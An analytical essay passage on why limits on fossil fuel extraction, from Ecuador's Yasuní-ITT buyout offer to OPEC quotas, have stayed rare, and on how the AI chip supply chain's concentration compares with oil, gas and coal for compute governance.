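Conservation groups had paid to protect land long before Harstad's paper. He cites a 1987 deal in which Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation paid $100,000 to take over $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt. In return, Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of its land. Ecuador tried something similar for oil on a far larger scale.

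In 2007, President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The oil lies in three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini, known together as ITT. In return, Ecuador wanted $3.6 billion over 13 years, half the income it expected to lose. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) describes the terms. Contributors who gave at least $50,000 received certificates they could redeem if Ecuador extracted the oil. The government could cancel the plan if it did not receive $100 million by the end of 2011.

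The price was low, at about 4.30 dollars a barrel, or just under 9 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil. If other producers had replaced 57 percent of the oil, as Prest and colleagues' central estimate implies, the cost would have been about 21 dollars per tonne of emissions avoided. Mongabay (2012) quotes Harstad as saying his results had strengthened his belief in such projects.

Very little money arrived. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, by mid-August 2013 contributors had committed 52.2 million dollars to the fund that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran, and had paid 10.2 million of it. Italy had promised 44 million and paid less than 4 million. Other counts of the pledges are higher. A news report that the campaign group Amazon Watch republished put unpaid pledges at 116 million, while Ecuador Times' *Yasuní initiative will be officially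 reverted* (2013) gave a total of about 300 million raised. Both put the money received at about 13 million, less than half a percent of the target.

Correa ended the initiative on 15 August 2013 and told Ecuadorians that their country had not been asking for charity (PBS 2013). The certificates could not prevent oil extraction, but they protected the buyers' money, and contributors got most of it back. The accounts in UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* show refunds of 8.6 million dollars by the end of 2014 and no transfers to any project.

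No coalition existed to act as the buyer, so this was not a full test of Harstad's scheme. Each government decided separately whether to give, and nearly all gave nothing, which is consistent with free-riding. Donors may also have disliked the threat in the offer. WGBH (2013) observed that the pitch could sound like blackmail. The threat was real, since Ecuador later drilled. Drilling had also become more attractive. The government valued the oil at 7.2 billion dollars in 2007, and by 2013 Correa was speaking of 18 billion, but the sum he asked for had not changed.

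### The oil field since the 2023 referendum

Ecuador's Constitutional Court gave the government one year to stop extraction if voters chose to end it, and they did in August 2023. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to close the field by March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Both deadlines have passed, but Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that extraction continues and that the government's plan would not complete the closure until 2034.

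| Period | Average output of the ITT field, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 54,446 |
| 2024 | 48,240 |
| First half of 2025 | about 44,000 |
| January to April 2026 | 43,000 |

The first two figures come from a July 2025 court filing by Bermeo Guarderas, who promoted the referendum, and the third from Human Rights Watch. The last is in Richani (2026), *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*. Output has fallen by about a fifth, though some of this may be normal oil field decline. Petroecuador, the state oil company, said it closed 10 of 246 wells in 2024 and would abandon 48 more in 2025, cutting output by almost 16,000 barrels a day, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025). But output in early 2026 was only 3.6 percent lower than a year earlier, which suggests the company did not carry out most of that plan.

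The government told the court in 2024 that it needed another five years and five months, the Associated Press reported. Bermeo Guarderas replies that plugging the wells permanently takes that long, but shutting the valves takes minutes. He is a party to the case, but Petroecuador's daily figures support him. When erosion threatened a pipeline in June 2024, output fell from 51,465 to 7,590 barrels a day within a week and was back above 50,000 about two weeks later. In September 2026 a blown fuse shut down 161 wells (Silva, 2026, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*).

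The delay has more to do with money than with engineering. Petroecuador estimates that closing the field would cost $800 million to $1.2 billion a year in revenue, according to BNamericas. President Daniel Noboa suggested postponing the closure by about 18 months so the income could help pay for his campaign against violent crime. In October 2026 his government announced a new oil auction for the end of the year, according to Amazon Watch's *Ecuador Announces Launch of New Oil Auction for End of 2026* (2026).

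Based on the field's output when Petroecuador made its estimate, the loss is roughly 40 to 55 dollars a barrel, compared with the 4.30 dollars Ecuador originally asked for. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ecuador asked for only half of its expected loss and the oil price has changed. But a field becomes more expensive to buy out once it is running. Before development, the owner still has to pay for wells and pipelines, so the field is near the expensive end of the order. Afterwards only the running costs remain, so the field moves toward the cheap end and E becomes more like B. Buyouts are therefore the best value before drilling starts.

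Ecuador's experience casts doubt on the assumption of secure ownership. If a national vote and two courts cannot close an oil field in three years, a foreign buyer could hardly count on a contract alone. The case is weaker evidence against leasing, because the vote and the court orders required Ecuador to give up the revenue without compensation, whereas a lease would replace some of it for as long as the wells stayed shut.

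### Why a chip factory differs from a deposit

Harstad suggests that his result could apply to other problems in which the harm depends on an input that countries can trade in advance. AI chips look like such an input. If governments wanted to limit the total supply of chips, they could pay some manufacturers to stop making them, as the AI researcher David Krueger has proposed. A government that only wants to deny chips to a rival has no reason to do this.

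The main objection is an inference from Harstad's model, which he built for fuel and did not apply to chips. In the model, trade changes who owns the deposits but not the total number of deposits or what they cost to extract. Geology makes this a reasonable simplification for oil, at least until owners find new fields. It is less reasonable for chip factories, because companies can build more of them.

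Suppose the six deposits in the example are chip factories, and that anyone can build another and make chips for 70 dollars each, including the cost of construction. The coalition buys E and F and closes its own costly factory, expecting the price to reach 100 dollars and world output to fall from 10 million chips to 8 million. Instead, newcomers build factories until the price is back at 70 dollars and output is 9.5 million, so the coalition gets only a quarter of the cut it paid for. It could buy out the newcomers as well, but this would raise the price again and attract others, some of whom might build factories just to sell them to the coalition. In the leakage formula, this means the other producers' elasticity of supply is extremely large.

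The buyout would still work for the years that newcomers need to build factories. After that, its effect would depend on whether they could get the machines and the know-how. The company that sold its factory would have an advantage, since it would still have its engineers and would now have the coalition's money. Chip production, unlike an oil field, can be moved after a sale, so a contract would have to forbid the company to build elsewhere, and the coalition would have to keep the closed factory's machines off the second-hand market.

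If governments also controlled the machines and know-how, the result could be different. To make the most advanced chips, newcomers need lithography machines that only ASML sells. If they could not buy these machines at any price, a higher chip price would not lead to new factories, and supply would be as inelastic as it is in the example after the coalition buys E and F. The machine controls would then prevent the leakage. Payments to factory owners would mainly compensate them, which might still be necessary to get their governments to agree.

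Paying to close a chip factory has one advantage over paying to leave oil in the ground, provided that nobody can build replacements. Oil can still be extracted decades later, so the buyer has to guard against that for as long as anyone wants oil. A closed chip factory becomes outdated as the technology improves, so after some years there is much less reason to reopen it.

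## Why limits on extraction stayed a small part of climate policy

Ecuador's offer found few buyers, and governments that want to leave fuel in the ground have mostly taken the simpler step of issuing no new licences. Campaigners have asked for much more. Newell and Carter trace calls for limits on production to the late 1980s. Since then, "keep it in the ground" campaigns have blockaded pipelines, challenged individual projects in court and pressed investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. They have won some national bans, but these cover very little of the world's output, and some have not lasted.

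### The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance

Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance at the UN climate talks in Glasgow in November 2021. The other core members were France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden and Wales, according to a founding statement from the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities, *At COP26, 11 National and Subnational Governments Launch*. California, New Zealand and Portugal joined as associate members.

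Core members of the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance promise to offer no new licences and to set a date for ending existing production. Associates need only take a smaller step, such as a partial moratorium or an end to public finance for drilling abroad, according to the alliance's *Our Members*. Members of a third group, "friends", support the alliance's declaration and are still working towards a policy. Even core members may let companies drill new wells under old licences, as E&E News' *International alliance forms to quit oil and gas* noted when the alliance launched.

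In the alliance's early years, its core and associate members together produced less than 1 percent of the world's oil and gas. France produced 0.02 percent of the world's oil and Italy produced 0.15 percent. If all the members had stopped producing at once, and other producers had replaced 57 percent of the loss, world output would have fallen by less than half a percent.

The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance has grown, but no large producer has joined and agreed to stop producing. At the 2022 climate talks only Fiji and Chile signed up, both as "friends", according to AFP's *Alliance to phase out hydrocarbons struggles to attract members* (2022). The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities now counts 25 national and regional governments in the alliance. In November 2026 Iraq, a major oil exporter, accepted the alliance's help with planning a more diverse economy, as Kazakhstan, Chad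 and Trinidad and Tobago had already done. The alliance's announcement, *Iraq establishes BOGA-NDC Partnership programme* (2026), describes support for planning and mentions no promise to pump less oil.

### Bans that did not last

In 2018 New Zealand stopped new oil and gas exploration everywhere except onshore in Taranaki, its main gas region. A later government lifted the ban in August 2025 and gave energy security as a reason, according to New Zealand Petroleum and Minerals' *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025 now law* (2025). Schuler (2026) reports in *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit* that the first new offshore permit came almost a year later.

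The country is short of gas, and many people there blame the ban. The industry association Energy Resources Aotearoa welcomed the permit and said the ban had done "lasting damage" (*Energy Sector*, 2026). Methanex, the country's largest gas user, plans to close its methanol plants in 2027 because gas supplies are declining. The blogger David Farrar called the ban one of the stupidest decisions of recent decades (*Thanks Labour*, 2026).

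The ban was probably not the main cause of a shortage that arrived so soon. Companies need years to find and develop a new field, so a halt to exploration in 2018 would mostly reduce output in the 2030s. Similarly, Ahlvik and colleagues found that higher production taxes reduced exploration but had no measurable effect on output from existing conventional fields. The ban could have reduced output sooner if it led companies to stop investing in their existing fields.

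Colombia's ban lasted about four years. President Gustavo Petro stopped awarding exploration contracts, but his successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive exploration. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports the new environment minister's claim that Petro's restrictions contributed to gas shortages and forced some industries to burn dirtier fuels. The objection about timing is even stronger in Colombia's case, because few fields go from a first licence to production in four years.

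Britain has moved in the other direction. In 2021 its government refused to join the alliance, and a spokesperson said that stopping gas production would put energy security and jobs at risk and increase imports. In November 2026 a different government introduced a bill to end the regulator's power to issue new North Sea licences. Companies could keep producing in areas they already hold, according to Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the same government had approved drilling at a disputed gas field, according to Euronews' *UK gives green light to controversial North Sea gas project* (2026).

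The next government can easily reverse a licensing ban because the fuel is still in the ground. Investment in wind turbines or electric cars is harder to undo because the money has been spent and people are already using what it bought.

### What producing countries plan for 2030

The Production Gap Report, which several research institutes publish together, adds up governments' plans for fossil fuel production and compares the total with what various temperature goals would allow. According to the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025), planned output in 2030 exceeds the middle of the range of pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C by these amounts:

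| Fuel | Planned 2030 output above the 1.5°C pathway |
|---|---|
| Coal | 500% |
| Gas | 92% |
| Oil | 31% |

Planned coal output is therefore six times the level on that pathway. Common Dreams reported that the gap for all three fuels together grew from 110 percent in the 2023 edition to 120 percent in the 2025 edition. The gap with a 2°C pathway grew from 69 to 77 percent.

The 2025 edition examines 20 countries that produce more than 82 percent of the world's fossil fuels. Seventeen of them plan to raise output of at least one fuel by 2030, according to the IISD, a research institute that helped write it. Only Norway, Britain and Australia plan to produce less oil and gas.

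These gaps do not show that extraction limits in particular have failed. The world burns nearly all the fuel it extracts, so weak carbon taxes and slow sales of electric cars would also leave a gap. Comparing planned production with governments' own climate pledges, which mostly concern emissions, gives a better measure of how much they have neglected supply. Governments plan to produce 35 percent more fossil fuel in 2030 than those pledges imply, and 141 percent more in 2050.

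Some of the planned fuel will probably go unsold. The Production Gap Report cites expectations that demand for each of coal, oil and gas will peak before 2030 under current policies. Each exporting government may believe that its own industry will outlast the others, which cannot be true for all of them.

### Leakage as an explanation

Extraction limits also have critics among environmentalists, who call them ineffective, costly for consumers and profitable for oil companies, according to *Climate Voices See Complications With Blocking New Oil and Gas* (McCarthy, 2026). The first complaint is about leakage, and it has long influenced economists. For many years, standard surveys of climate policy compared carbon taxes with emissions trading and left out extraction limits. The 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, did not mention any extraction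 limits in its chapter on national policies.

As a reason to prefer limits on use, leakage is weak, because those limits leak about as much.

Leakage also seems unlikely to have driven governments' decisions. Ministers seldom mention world supply elasticities when they reject a ban, though they do use a domestic version of the same argument. The British spokesperson who warned about imports and the Colombian minister who complained about dirtier fuels both assumed that something else would replace the missing gas. But they were more concerned with who would supply the replacement and what it would cost than with its effect on world emissions.

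### Where the UN counts emissions

Under UN rules, countries report the emissions on their own territory. When a German driver burns Norwegian petrol, Germany reports the carbon dioxide. Norway reports only the emissions from extracting and refining the oil in Norway, which are a small part of the total.

These rules give exporters little reason to restrict extraction. Suppose Norway closes an oil field whose output would have caused 10 million tonnes of emissions abroad and half a million at home. Based on Fæhn and colleagues' main estimate, world emissions might fall by about 3.5 million tonnes, but Norway could report a reduction of only half a million. If it spent the same money on electric buses, it could count nearly all the fuel savings in its own accounts, including fuel that drivers in other countries burned instead.

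But countries can pledge to limit production, because the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each one write its own climate plan and include any kind of measure. Newell and Carter note that very few of these plans limit production. The accounting rules may discourage extraction limits, but they cannot explain why governments that could have pledged them chose not to. Nor do they discourage limits in a country that burns most of its own coal, because closing its mines and burning less would lower the emissions it reports.

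### Income from fossil fuels

Governments that own fuel usually want to sell it. In Colombia, taxes on the fossil fuel industry and income from Ecopetrol, the partly state-owned oil company, made up about 9 percent of central government revenue. Newell and Carter describe heavy pressure on Petro from foreign oil companies and the Colombian Petroleum Association. All 20 countries in the Production Gap Report give their fossil fuel producers substantial financial and policy support.

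Poorer countries may also depend on donors who want their fuel. Newell and Carter report that at a private meeting during UN climate talks, delegates from many aid-dependent countries said they supported an international framework to limit production but feared that saying so publicly would antagonise donors. This was a single meeting, organised by one of the two researchers, but later events make the fear easy to understand. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European governments that had urged African countries to leave their gas in the ground began negotiating to buy it. Italy made deals with Angola, Algeria and the Republic of Congo.

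If governments decide based on income, the countries that adopt bans should be those with the least to lose, and the alliance's membership fits this prediction well. Concern about income would also explain why the 20 largest producers have done so little. Compensation could in theory change their position, but Ecuador raised less than half a percent of what it asked for, which gave other governments little reason to try.

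Newell and Carter think that bans by small producers can still matter by making production limits seem normal and putting pressure on others. The evidence for this is limited. The alliance has more than doubled in size, and Britain now proposes something its government rejected in 2021. But Colombia, the best example of the idea spreading to a country that depended on fossil fuels, has since withdrawn.

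### Visible prices and cheaper clean energy

In January 2026 American climate commentators debated whether to keep opposing new pipelines and drilling. Matt Yglesias, a political writer, had argued in the *New York Times* that liberals should oppose oil and gas less. He thought this could make energy more affordable and win over conservative states and trade unions, whose votes any climate law would need. Instead of limits on supply, he wanted stricter methane rules and the use of electric equipment at oil and gas sites. He also said American oil and gas cause fewer emissions than foreign alternatives.

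That last claim is doubtful for Permian Basin oil, whose emissions are about average at best, though his proposed methane rules would reduce them.

Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman, replied that the world had already overshot its climate goals and could recover only by leaving fossil fuels in the ground. He argued that politicians sometimes have to do what is necessary even when it is unpopular.

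The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reviews the dispute in The Climate Brink's *Keep it in the ground?* and mostly favors reducing demand. He observes that voters in the United States care more about economic problems than about climate change, and that some politicians quickly switched to calling for more drilling when petrol prices rose. He thinks making clean energy cheap has a much better chance of working than making fossil fuels expensive. He cites 35 countries, with 27 percent of world emissions, whose emissions fell between 2015 and 2024 as they installed clean energy and closed or cut back fossil fuel plants.

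Hausfather unusually counts carbon taxes as supply-side policies, because they make fossil fuels more expensive, and uses "demand-side" mainly for subsidies to clean alternatives. His argument about prices therefore applies to carbon taxes as much as to drilling bans, and his example of a failure is Canada's carbon tax, most of which the government abandoned in 2025. Visible prices can explain why subsidies did better than both, but not why so many more governments adopted carbon taxes than extraction limits, since a tax is more visible than a limit.

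Cheap clean energy also explains only part of the record. Solar panels, batteries and wind turbines have become much cheaper since about 2010, but extraction limits were already rare in the 1990s, when these technologies were expensive. The wave of national bans came after 2017, as prices were falling. A country can give up its gas more easily if it can replace it cheaply, so clean energy may help both kinds of policy. It could even make extraction limits more useful. Hausfather points out that declining demand for oil and gas will lower their prices and make clean energy less competitive. He suggests using a carbon tax to keep the price from dropping, which a limit on production would also do.

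The disagreement is sharpest over natural gas. Coal use in the United States has fallen by 60 percent, mostly because cheap gas and renewables replaced it in power stations, and a limit on gas drilling could have slowed this change. Casten objects that escaping methane makes gas worse for the climate than coal. Hausfather calculates that a new gas plant would be worse for the climate than the existing coal plant it replaces only if more than 5.1 percent of the gas escaped, measured over 20 years, or more than 13.1 percent, measured over 100 years. He thinks the real figure is 2 or 3 percent. If he is right, gas is better for the climate than the coal it replaces but much worse than solar or wind power.

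None of this is an argument against restricting coal. Hausfather wants countries to phase it out as fast as possible, and supporters of extraction limits think new coal mines are the best place to start. Coal also has by far the largest production gap.

### Monitoring and public support

Supporters of extraction limits say critics underestimate the policy's political advantages. They point out that governments already restrict the supply of other harmful products, including asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They also think fossil fuels should be easier to restrict than emissions, for practical reasons.

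Extraction is easier to monitor than emissions. Owners of power stations and factories know more about their emissions than a trading scheme's inspectors do, and regulators usually exempt small emitters to keep costs down. A limit at the mine or well affects every later user through the price. Other governments can also check that limit, which may make them more willing to adopt their own.

Limits on new mines also avoid the difficulty of closing mines that have already been built. Suppose a mine costs 1 billion dollars to build and its coal then costs 30 dollars a tonne to extract. The owner may need a price of 60 dollars a tonne to justify building the mine, but once it exists, the owner will keep digging at any price above 30, even if the original investors lose their money. A later carbon tax would have to be very high to close the mine, whereas a ban could have prevented its construction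 at much lower cost.

Supporters of extraction limits argue that people care more about a dirty mine near their town than about an invisible gas, and expect mining companies to bear the cost of a ban. If the country exports the fuel, foreign buyers pay much of the higher price. Existing producers might support a ban on new mines because it protects them from competition.

The evidence for these political claims is mostly indirect. Surveys in North America found more support for taxes on extraction than for taxes on energy use, consistent with the idea that voters expect producers to pay. But New Zealand's industry association campaigned against a ban even though it protected existing members from new competitors. Gas is expensive to ship, so a country that restricts its own supply cannot easily replace it with imports, and its consumers pay much of the cost. The argument about foreign buyers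 is therefore stronger for oil and coal.

The argument that extraction limits are easier to monitor is stronger, but it applies only after governments have agreed to a limit, and most never have.

### OPEC's quotas

Governments agree to restrict oil production when it makes them money. OPEC introduced quotas for its members in the early 1980s, and since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and several other exporters. In April 2020, after demand collapsed because of the pandemic, this larger group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of the world's usual output. No climate policy has removed nearly as much oil from the market so quickly.

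The size of the group makes restraint profitable. The table below uses the leakage formula to show the effects of a producer cutting its output by 5 percent. The figures for the first months use a demand elasticity of −0.1 and a supply elasticity of 0.02 for other producers. The long-run figures use −0.4 and 0.5.

| Who cuts output by 5 percent | Change in world price | Change in its revenue |
|---|---|---|
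| A country with 1% of the market, first months | +0.4% | −4.6% |
| A group with 40% of the market, first months | +18% | +12% |
| The same group, long run | +2.9% | −2.3% |

The small country's revenue falls nearly in proportion to its output. The large group's revenue rises at first, because buyers and other producers have little time to adjust. In the long run its revenue falls slightly, though it saves the cost of extraction and still has the oil to sell later.

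Each OPEC member would earn more by exceeding its own quota while the others kept to theirs, and many have done so. In the first half of the 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its output by about two thirds to support the price while other members sold more than they had agreed. It then raised its output and let the price collapse in 1986. Oil output was fairly easy to estimate throughout this period, so Saudi Arabia could see that others were cheating. Good monitoring did not solve the problem because Saudi Arabia's main way to punish them was to lower the price for everyone, including itself.

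OPEC's experience also weakens the idea that producers oppose climate limits simply because they would lose income. Suppose every producer joined a plan to cut world oil output by 15 percent over 15 years. If the elasticity of demand were −0.4 and nothing else changed, the price would rise by about 50 percent and producers' total revenue by about 28 percent, and fuel users would pay for the increase. Environmentalists who complain that supply limits enrich oil companies are right about the effect, which could help persuade those companies to accept a limit.

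Oil exporters have not proposed a climate limit on extraction themselves because they would have to agree on how to share the cuts, which OPEC finds difficult even when the cuts are small and temporary. Higher prices would also encourage their customers to buy electric cars. OPEC can raise output again when a high price threatens future demand, but a climate limit would have to keep tightening until very little oil was still used. By then, producers would be selling too few barrels for the higher price to make up for the lost sales.

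### The 2026 energy crisis

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the world's oil supply by about the same 15 percent, but all at once, and the price of American crude nearly doubled. Under the gradual plan, the price would rise by less than 3 percent a year, and people would have time to replace their cars and boilers. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a planned limit, but better evidence of how governments behave when fuel is scarce.

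Some people cited the crisis as a reason to extract more. Farrar argued that it had shown that relying on imported energy made New Zealand vulnerable. New Zealand had repealed its ban six months before the war began, so the war cannot have caused the repeal, but it gave opponents of the ban a strong new argument. Colombia changed its policy after an election in the crisis year, but its new president is on the political right and might have ended the ban anyway.

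Britain's government used the same crisis to argue for a ban on new licences, which it included in its Energy Independence Bill. It also kept existing fields open and approved drilling at another. These decisions were largely consistent, because fields under new licences would have produced nothing for years, too late to help with the shortage, whereas the approved field might produce gas much sooner.

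Investors seem to have expected the crisis to help clean energy. More than 85 percent of respondents to a survey by UKSIF, a British association for sustainable investment, predicted more financing for renewables, according to a summary on the page of BusinessGreen's *Oil and gas majors claim progress against greenhouse gas goals*. Members of such an association are likely to be optimistic about renewables, and the financing they predicted may not have followed.

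In the United States, attention stayed on the price of petrol. It fell by 49 cents a gallon in one month as hopes rose for an end to the war, but President Trump was frustrated that it had not fallen as far as the price of oil, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump is frustrated gasoline prices don't mirror oil's decline*. He is therefore unlikely to welcome limits on extraction, which are designed to raise petrol prices.

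Energy security can be an argument for or against limits on extraction, as it was in Britain and New Zealand. In a crisis, governments consistently avoided further cuts to the fuel available to them that year. Most licensing bans reduce supply only later, which makes them easier to adopt in a crisis but also gives the next government plenty of time to repeal them.

### How much depends on the number of producers

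Leakage between producers and the difficulty of coordinating them are the explanations that depend most on the number of producers. If three countries owned all the world's oil and one cut its output, only two others could replace it, and an agreement among all three would end this leakage. The cuts would have to be divided among three governments instead of dozens, and each would quickly notice if another cheated. An alliance of willing producers could no longer consist entirely of countries with almost no oil.

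Income would give the three owners reasons both for and against limiting extraction. When there are many producers, a country that bans extraction alone loses revenue and barely changes the price. The three owners could raise the price together and earn more by selling less, as OPEC does. But each would depend on oil far more than most exporters do now, and they would choose the output that made them richest, which might be well above what is compatible with a safe climate.

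The other obstacles would remain. Buyers would see the price rise, and voters would punish governments for it. Importing countries would probably worry more about energy security with three suppliers than with dozens. Exporters would get little credit in UN accounts for leaving oil in the ground, and subsidies for solar panels would be more popular than expensive petrol. A limit is much easier to enforce on a few producers, but someone with power over them must also be willing to impose it.

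## How concentrated the AI chip supply chain is, compared with oil and coal

Several stages of AI chip production have only about three producers, and one stage has a single producer, while every fuel has more than three. How long a government could use such a chokepoint depends on how quickly a new producer could replace the missing supply.

### From design software to data centres

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand, so they use software to arrange the transistors, check the wiring and simulate the chip before a factory makes it. Three companies had about three quarters of world sales of this software in 2024. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is the American-based arm of a German company. The software has to match each factory's process in detail, so these companies work with the factories for years before a new process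 is available. A newcomer would probably need most of a decade to offer a full set of tools for the most advanced chips.

Nvidia leads the next stage, chip design, but estimates of its share differ. According to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provide just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon providing much of the rest. Epoch AI's figure includes chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres, which the 90 percent figure probably leaves out.

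Design is the easiest part of chip production to enter. A new design takes roughly two years once its makers have decided what it should do. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs, according to a count cited by Cailian Press (财联社). They can see the potential profit in Nvidia's best chips, which sell for about $30,000 each at a 75 percent margin, much of it economic rent. But Nvidia has locked in a large amount of TSMC's advanced capacity, and most of its serious rivals need the same factories, so a hundred more designers would do little to increase the number of chips.

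The factories depend in turn on ASML, the only company that sells machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Sastry and colleagues note that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A company starting from nothing would probably need more than ten years. Factories can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

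In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market, which covers chips made to other companies' designs, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include simple chips for cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's lead in the advanced chips that AI needs.

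A rough calculation gives a minimum for that lead. TSMC earns 79 percent of its wafer revenue from its more advanced processes, known as 7 nanometres and below (박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). That is about 57 percent of all foundry revenue. Even if everything Samsung and SMIC made were equally advanced, TSMC would still have more than 80 percent of the advanced market. In 2020 its share of a similar category was about 90 percent.

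Even TSMC needed almost five years to start volume production at its first advanced plant in Arizona, which it announced in May 2020. A newcomer would take longer, because it would also have to learn how to make most of the chips on each wafer work. Samsung owns the same EUV machines and has decades of experience, but it is still far behind TSMC. TSMC's position lets it keep 58.7 percent of its revenue as operating profit. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers and customers have noticed the company becoming more open about its bargaining power.

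AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. Only three companies sell it in large quantities. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of revenue, and the American company Micron had 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) SK hynix's share had been 58 percent three months earlier. Based on export statistics, the investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter (권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

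So the ranking of the three companies can change within months, but no fourth company has yet taken a noticeable share. Other firms make ordinary memory and might one day make HBM, but the same three companies had 87 percent of that wider market in the third quarter, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). The other firms would probably need several years to start making HBM. Even SK hynix had trouble with the latest generation, when a problem with the timing of data signals delayed customers' approval.

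Packaging plants then mount the processor and its memory side by side on a thin base of silicon. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips and passes some of it to specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. These specialists already package other kinds of chip, so they could take on more of this work within two or three years. Packaging has often limited the supply of AI chips, but it is a weaker long-term chokepoint than fabrication.

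Data centres are the last stage, and the concentration there is among chip buyers. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Anyone with enough money, electricity and chips can build a data centre in one to three years, so these five companies could not keep a newcomer out for long.

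### The largest producers of oil, gas and coal

The table shows the stages of the chip supply chain alongside the approximate shares of the largest fuel producers in 2024, before the war with Iran disrupted the market. It lists companies for chips and countries for fuels because governments decide who may extract fuel on their territory.

| Product | Largest producer | Its share | Three largest together |
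|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 100% |
| Foundry chips of all kinds | TSMC | 72.5% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Chip design software | Synopsys | 31% | 74% |
| Coal | China | 52% | 72% |
| Natural gas | United States | 25% | 47% |
| Oil | United States | 21% | 43% |

Comparing companies with companies would make the difference larger. Saudi Aramco, the biggest oil company, pumps only about a tenth of the world's oil.

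Coal production is concentrated in China, which mines a larger share of the world's coal than Synopsys sells of the world's chip design software. But China burns nearly all its coal itself and imports more, so other countries hardly depend on Chinese coal, and China could not use its share to put pressure on them. If China wanted to cut the world's coal use, though, its decision would matter more than every other country's combined. A large share of production is enough to limit the total supply, but denying a product to someone also requires that they cannot get it elsewhere.

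New companies can also enter the fuel industry more easily than the chip industry. A large offshore oil field may take ten years to develop, about as long as a new chip-design software business, but companies in dozens of countries know how to do it and can hire the equipment. American shale producers can drill a well in weeks.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute to govern AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They were comparing compute with AI's other inputs, such as data, algorithms and talent. Oil is a tougher comparison for compute because it is also a physical object.

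Large clusters of chips are detectable mainly because they use so much power. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is enough for tens of thousands of American homes. In 2023, only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Governments can find most such buildings from satellite images and power contracts, although someone could hide one underground, and satellite images don't show what the chips are doing.

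The oil industry is about as hard to hide as the chip industry, because oil fields, pipelines and tankers are easy to see. Oil shipments are harder to hide than chip shipments. A 30,000-dollar chip fits in a rucksack, while the same value of oil, at 70 dollars a barrel, is about 430 barrels and weighs nearly 60 tonnes.

A good is excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. Oil and chips are both excludable, but in different ways. A seller of oil loses all control once the buyer has it, and oil from different fields mixes easily in a tank, which makes its origin hard to prove. A chip has a serial number and lasts for years. An owner who rents out chips, as Google and Amazon do to Anthropic, can cut off a customer at any time. But renting also lets a customer use a chip from another continent without the chip crossing a border, a problem that oil does not have.

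Anyone with access to the chips can easily quantify compute, but outsiders know much less about chips than about oil. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* pieces together its figures from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and in most of its 90 percent confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. If there are actually 1 million of some chip, an estimate could be 700,000 or 1.4 million. Published estimates of world oil output usually agree within a few percent when they use the same definition of oil.

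Governments could close most of this gap by making chip companies report their sales. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, among other measures. Chips would still differ from oil in that two developers with identical chips can get very different results if one has better algorithms, whereas a barrel of a given oil releases nearly the same carbon dioxide whoever burns it.

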